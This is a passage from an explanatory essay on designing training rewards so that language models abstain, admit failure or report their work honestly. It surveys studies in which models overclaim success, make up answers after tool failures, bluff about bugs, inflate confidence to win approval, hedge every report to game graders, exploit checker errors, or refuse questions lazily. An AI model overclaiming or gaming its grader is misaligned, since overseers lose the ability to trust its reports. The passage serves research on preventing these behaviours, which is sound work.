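They found another problem in the versions of GRPO that rescale each group's scores. If one attempt in a group of eight answers and the other seven abstain, a right answer scores about +2.65 after rescaling and a wrong one −2.65, whether the developer set the penalty for errors at 1 point or 9. A model that seldom answers will therefore learn to answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, even if the developer wanted it to be 90 percent sure.

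Other researchers have trained models to abstain without this problem. *TruthRL* (2025) used rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the model made up fewer answers without refusing every question. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting the reward for abstaining gave direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and invented answers. Che and colleagues reply that *TruthRL* used a penalty of 1, which rescaling leaves unchanged, and may have used questions easy enough that answering them all did not lose points. This fits the maze result, where the network gave up when the safe square gave a higher reward than an average attempt. The risk of collapse thus depends on how hard the training tasks are for the model, which developers can measure in advance.

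Training can discourage lazy refusals by setting a separate reward for refusing each question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) first estimates how often the model gets each question right, then gives a larger reward for refusing the questions it usually gets wrong. Refusing a question that it gets right 90 percent of the time might earn a reward of only 0.1. The reward also falls if the model refuses too often overall. This method judges refusals by the model's earlier results, which go out of date as the model improves.

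### Scoring the model's confidence

Che and colleagues' own remedy is to remove the option to abstain. The model answers every question and gives its confidence as a number between 0 and 1, and the developer later discards answers whose confidence falls below some cut-off. The confidence is scored as 1 minus the square of the difference between that number and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model gets the highest average score by stating its true chance of being right.

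On its own, however, this score rewards failure. A model that is right 40 percent of the time and reports 40 percent confidence averages 0.76, while one that always answers wrongly and reports zero confidence gets a perfect 1. The developer has to add a bonus for right answers, and Che and colleagues proved that this bonus should carry more weight than the confidence score. With a bonus of 2 points, the first model averages 1.56 and the second still gets 1.

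*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes RLCR, an earlier method that gives the two parts equal weight. This leaves the model almost no pressure to improve on questions it nearly always gets wrong. When Arora and colleagues trained a model with RLCR, its accuracy on AIME problems peaked around step 400 and then declined, while its confidence scores generally kept improving.

In Che and colleagues' three runs with the larger bonus, the share of questions on which the model was confident enough to answer rose from 47 to about 80 percent, and accuracy rose from 43 to 69 percent. But the researchers used a small added component to read the model's confidence from its internal state, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would state its doubts honestly in words.

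A confidence score can also stop working if the model is rewarded when people use its answer. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, analysed reports that are rewarded for both accuracy and approval. Suppose approval adds 0.04 to the reward. A model that is 60 percent sure loses only 0.0225 on average by claiming to be 75 percent sure, so it will exaggerate if 75 percent is enough for approval. A developer who wants to approve answers that are at least 60 percent likely to be right should therefore require a claim of 80 percent, because a model that is 60 percent sure loses exactly 0.04 on average by claiming 80. Models that are 60 to 80 percent sure will then all claim 80, but those below 60 would lose more than approval adds. Che and colleagues avoid the problem by applying the cut-off only after training, when approval no longer affects the score.

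### Paying for an admission

The agent whose software repair has failed can no longer abstain. Suppose it earns 1 for a repair that works, 0.4 for admitting a failure, and nothing for hiding one. If it has a 10 percent chance of success, an honest attempt earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.46 on average, while failing on purpose and admitting it earns 0.4. Trying is better whenever the agent has any chance of success, which was not true when it could earn 0.4 only by stopping. But the advantage of trying is 0.06, down from 0.1 when admissions earn nothing, so a generous reward for admissions weakens the pressure to get better at the task.

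The reward can be much smaller than that. If false claims of success fool the grader one time in ten, any reward above 0.1 makes admitting failure the better choice. Like the FAA's waiver for pilots, the reward goes only to those who report.

Training also requires checking whether the repair failed. If the grader rewards admissions of failure when the repair failed but doesn't penalize them when it worked, an agent can earn the reward by adding "this may not work" to every report, and users will learn nothing from the warning. An agent should therefore lose points for reporting failure when the software works, which only a grader that runs the software can detect. Developers can run such checks during training even where users can't, and may hope that the agent continues to report honestly afterward.

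Feng and colleagues note that earlier work has given models a separate channel for honest reports of failure, with its own reward, and that such rewards can be effective. In three small runs of their own on the Countdown puzzle, a direct reward could create or restore admissions of failure. It failed in some of their programming experiments because the model had stopped producing accurate failure reports, which left nothing to reward. Even if a model still admits failure once in 10,000 attempts, a run as long as Feng's main ones will contain only about one admission to reward. The developer would first have to teach the behaviour again, for instance from written examples.

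### Holding on to an honest habit

It may be easier to keep a model from losing the habit of admitting failure. Feng's 20 identical training runs produced models that differed widely in how often they did so. The researchers reduced this variation with reference anchoring, which penalises a model for drifting from its behaviour before reinforcement learning. They applied the penalty only to failed attempts with a properly formatted answer, so the model remained free to change wherever it succeeded.

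On Countdown, anchoring made the small model's admission rate vary less between runs, cutting its standard deviation from 0.189 to 0.089. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the standard deviation fell from 0.281 to 0.090. Anchoring also lowered the small model's solve rate by about 6 percentage points on Countdown and about 8 points on the shortest-path task. The larger model's solve rate rose by about 7 points, but that is one model on one task, and Feng and colleagues don't conclude that larger models can be anchored without solving fewer problems.

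Some of the improvement on Countdown came from slower learning. Ordinary models that had reached the same skill as the anchored ones had a spread of 0.139, so anchoring accounted for only part of the original gap. Anchoring seems to work mostly by restraining the model's reasoning during a failed attempt, rather than the sentence that admits the failure. Protecting only the text around the admission made no detectable difference. Honesty and skill may have been hard to separate in the small models because the penalty acts on the same reasoning that the model must change to solve more puzzles.

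Anchoring is attractive because the grader only has to check whether the answer was wrong, not whether the report is true. For the same reason, it makes a model consistent but not necessarily honest. A model that hid its failures before reinforcement learning would presumably go on hiding them. In the small Countdown models, false claims of success made up 18 percent of failures with or without anchoring. In the larger model, anchoring reduced them from 27 to 14 percent, and failures that ended in silence fell from 21 to 2 percent.

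### Who checks the report?

A grader that reads only the agent's summary cannot reward honesty, because it cannot tell whether the summary is true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified 339 false or unsupported claims made by coding agents and found that 69.3 percent overstated success. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a grader may rate an honest account of partial work below a claim to have finished, but the paper did not test whether such grading causes overclaiming.

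The grader can instead check each claim against records. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) did this for a customer-support agent, comparing its statements with the company's knowledge base and the recorded output of its tools. The reward was the share of claims supported, multiplied by a score from 0.3 to 1 for how well the answer met the customer's need. An accurate but useless answer earned 0.3, and a responsive answer with half its claims unsupported earned 0.5. The trained agent gave a text answer 88.9 percent of the time, and 8.6 percent of those answers contained invented material.

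An agent can also supply the evidence itself. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked models whether a program had a bug. A model that answered "buggy" earned a reward only if it gave an input on which the program failed. "Correct" earned a smaller but certain reward, because tests can't prove that a program has no bugs, so a model could safely bluff by calling a buggy program correct. If a model's evidence is valid 70 percent of the time, honesty and bluffing earn the same on average when the reward for a proven bug is 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times the reward for the bluff. In seven set-ups, which included logic puzzles and school mathematics as well as code, no run with rewards above that ratio ended in near-total bluffing.

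Checking the evidence helped even when it didn't change the average reward at the start. In the logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov compared a grader that checked the evidence with one that rewarded honest verdicts at random, as often as the untrained model's evidence would have passed. They set the reward 5 percent below the break-even point. All four models trained with the checking grader bluffed more at first, then recovered and gave the honest verdict on 68 to 85 percent of the relevant puzzles. All four trained with random rewards collapsed. Only the checking grader gave more reward for better evidence, so those models learned to produce it, and honest verdicts came to earn more than bluffing.

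Too large a reward led to false reports. At three times the break-even level, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest rewarding checked evidence generously at first and reducing the reward once the model has improved. On harder puzzles, models trained this way stayed at least 67 percent honest at the reduced reward level, while models that started at that level fell to between 4 and 15 percent. The models were judging programs and puzzles they were given, so they had no failures of their own to report.

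A developer can get closer to rewarding honest reports without rewarding failure by deliberately breaking some training tasks. According to *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), agents trained by reinforcement learning often noticed that a tool was missing and made up an answer anyway, because they were rewarded as if every task were solvable. If a developer removed the tool from some of the training tasks, the correct response to those tasks would be to report that it was missing, and that report could earn the full reward. The developer would know which tasks were broken, so an agent that blamed a working tool would earn nothing. This works for faults that developers can plant, but not for an agent's own bad reasoning.

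Some false reports can be prevented without new training. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10 to 25 percent of cases. They reported the failure honestly when the tool's response clearly marked it as one. Adding one sentence to the instructions, naming a failure state the agent could use, cut dishonest answers about tenfold and left a marker that ordinary software can search for.

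Any checker makes mistakes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that rewarding true answers also rewards honesty, even if the checker sometimes errs at random. But if the agent can learn a pattern in the errors, it may do better by saying what the checker will wrongly accept. Developers could guard against this by having a second, independent checker repeat some of the measurements, as the researchers in Gujarat did with their pollution auditors.
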